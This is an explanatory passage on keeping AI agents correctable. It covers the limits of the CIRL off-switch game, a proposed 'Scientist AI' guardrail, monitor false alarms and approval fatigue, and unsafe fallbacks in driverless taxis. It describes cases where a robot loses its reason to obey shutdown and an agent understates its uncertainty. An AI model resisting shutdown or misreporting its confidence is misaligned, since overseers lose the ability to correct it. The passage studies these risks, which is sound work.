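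More learning may not fix this, because further evidence can make the robot confident in a wrong goal if the true one isn't among those it considers possible. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) constructs examples in which programmers' errors remove the robot's reason to obey a shutdown command. The game still helps show what would make a system accept correction, but it doesn't provide a way to give a language model such goals. Some designers therefore prefer a shutdown mechanism that works however confident the system is.

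*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and answer questions with probabilities, but would have no goals and wouldn't act. One part would generate theories that fit the evidence, and another would answer questions by weighing those theories. Suppose a theory with 90% of the weight implies that an action is harmless, while one with 10% implies that it will cause a disaster. The system would report a 10% risk, whereas a system that relied only on the most likely theory would report none.

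Bengio and colleagues suggest using such a system as a guardrail that blocks an agent's action if the probability of harm is too high. This would separate the estimate of risk from the agent proposing the action, which addresses the worry that an agent might understate its own uncertainty.

The proposal faces several objections. Nobody can weigh all possible theories exactly, so the system would need approximations, which could miss the one theory that predicts disaster. A user could also use the system much like an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve a goal and then carrying it out. Finally, companies may prefer systems that act. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) had already argued that agents will outcompete purely advisory systems, partly because choosing what to look up or compute makes a system more capable. The guardrail partly meets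 this last objection, since companies could still use agents, but safety then depends on how accurate the guardrail's probabilities are and where people set the limit.

### When asking or stopping does harm

False alarms add up over many steps, just as errors do. If a monitor wrongly stops an agent at 1% of correct steps, and the false alarms are independent, it will interrupt 39.5% of flawless 50-step runs. A company with 1,000 such runs a day would get about 395 needless interruptions. If the monitor checked only the two steps in each run that couldn't be undone, it would interrupt about 2% of runs, or 20 a day. But it wouldn't catch mistakes at the other 48 steps, some of which could lead the agent to confidently take the wrong irreversible action.

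People who get too many approval requests may start approving them by habit. In the off-switch game, waiting for a person who approves everything has the same value as acting at once, so the check provides no protection. It may even do harm if managers believe somebody examined each action. A request that requires a specific answer is harder to approve without thinking. For example, a user has to look at the addresses to answer "Which of these two addresses is yours?" but can answer "Approve this transfer?" with a click.

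Plaut accepts that asking for help becomes impractical when each supervisor is responsible for too many agents, but argues that nobody should deploy agents in high-stakes settings without at least partial supervision. He adds that an agent needs a cautious way to behave until help arrives, because people take time to respond.

For some systems, stopping can be dangerous. A car that stops in a motorway lane may cause a crash. Requests for human help can also arrive all at once, as they did when a power cut in San Francisco disabled traffic lights in December 2025. Waymo's driverless taxis can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation. According to Waymo, the surge in requests caused delays that added to the congestion. The taxis were all uncertain at the same time for the same reason, so average demand was no guide to how many staff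 they would need.

Moving out of the way can be dangerous too. In San Francisco in October 2023, another car struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped, but then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over is normally a sensible fallback after a collision, but the system wrongly chose it here because it had misjudged what had happened.

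Whether an agent should stop depends on more than its chance of failure. Lin and colleagues recommend comparing the expected result of intervening with that of continuing. Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of being wrong in each of three situations. If it is about to send a confidential file, asking first takes a minute and may prevent a serious leak. If it has already sent the file, asking whether the address was right won't bring it back, though a prompt report might limit the damage. If it is driving through a busy junction, stopping may be more dangerous than continuing slowly to the other side. Developers have to design and test a fallback for each kind of situation before deployment, because a system that is unsure what is happening may also be unsure which fallback is safe.
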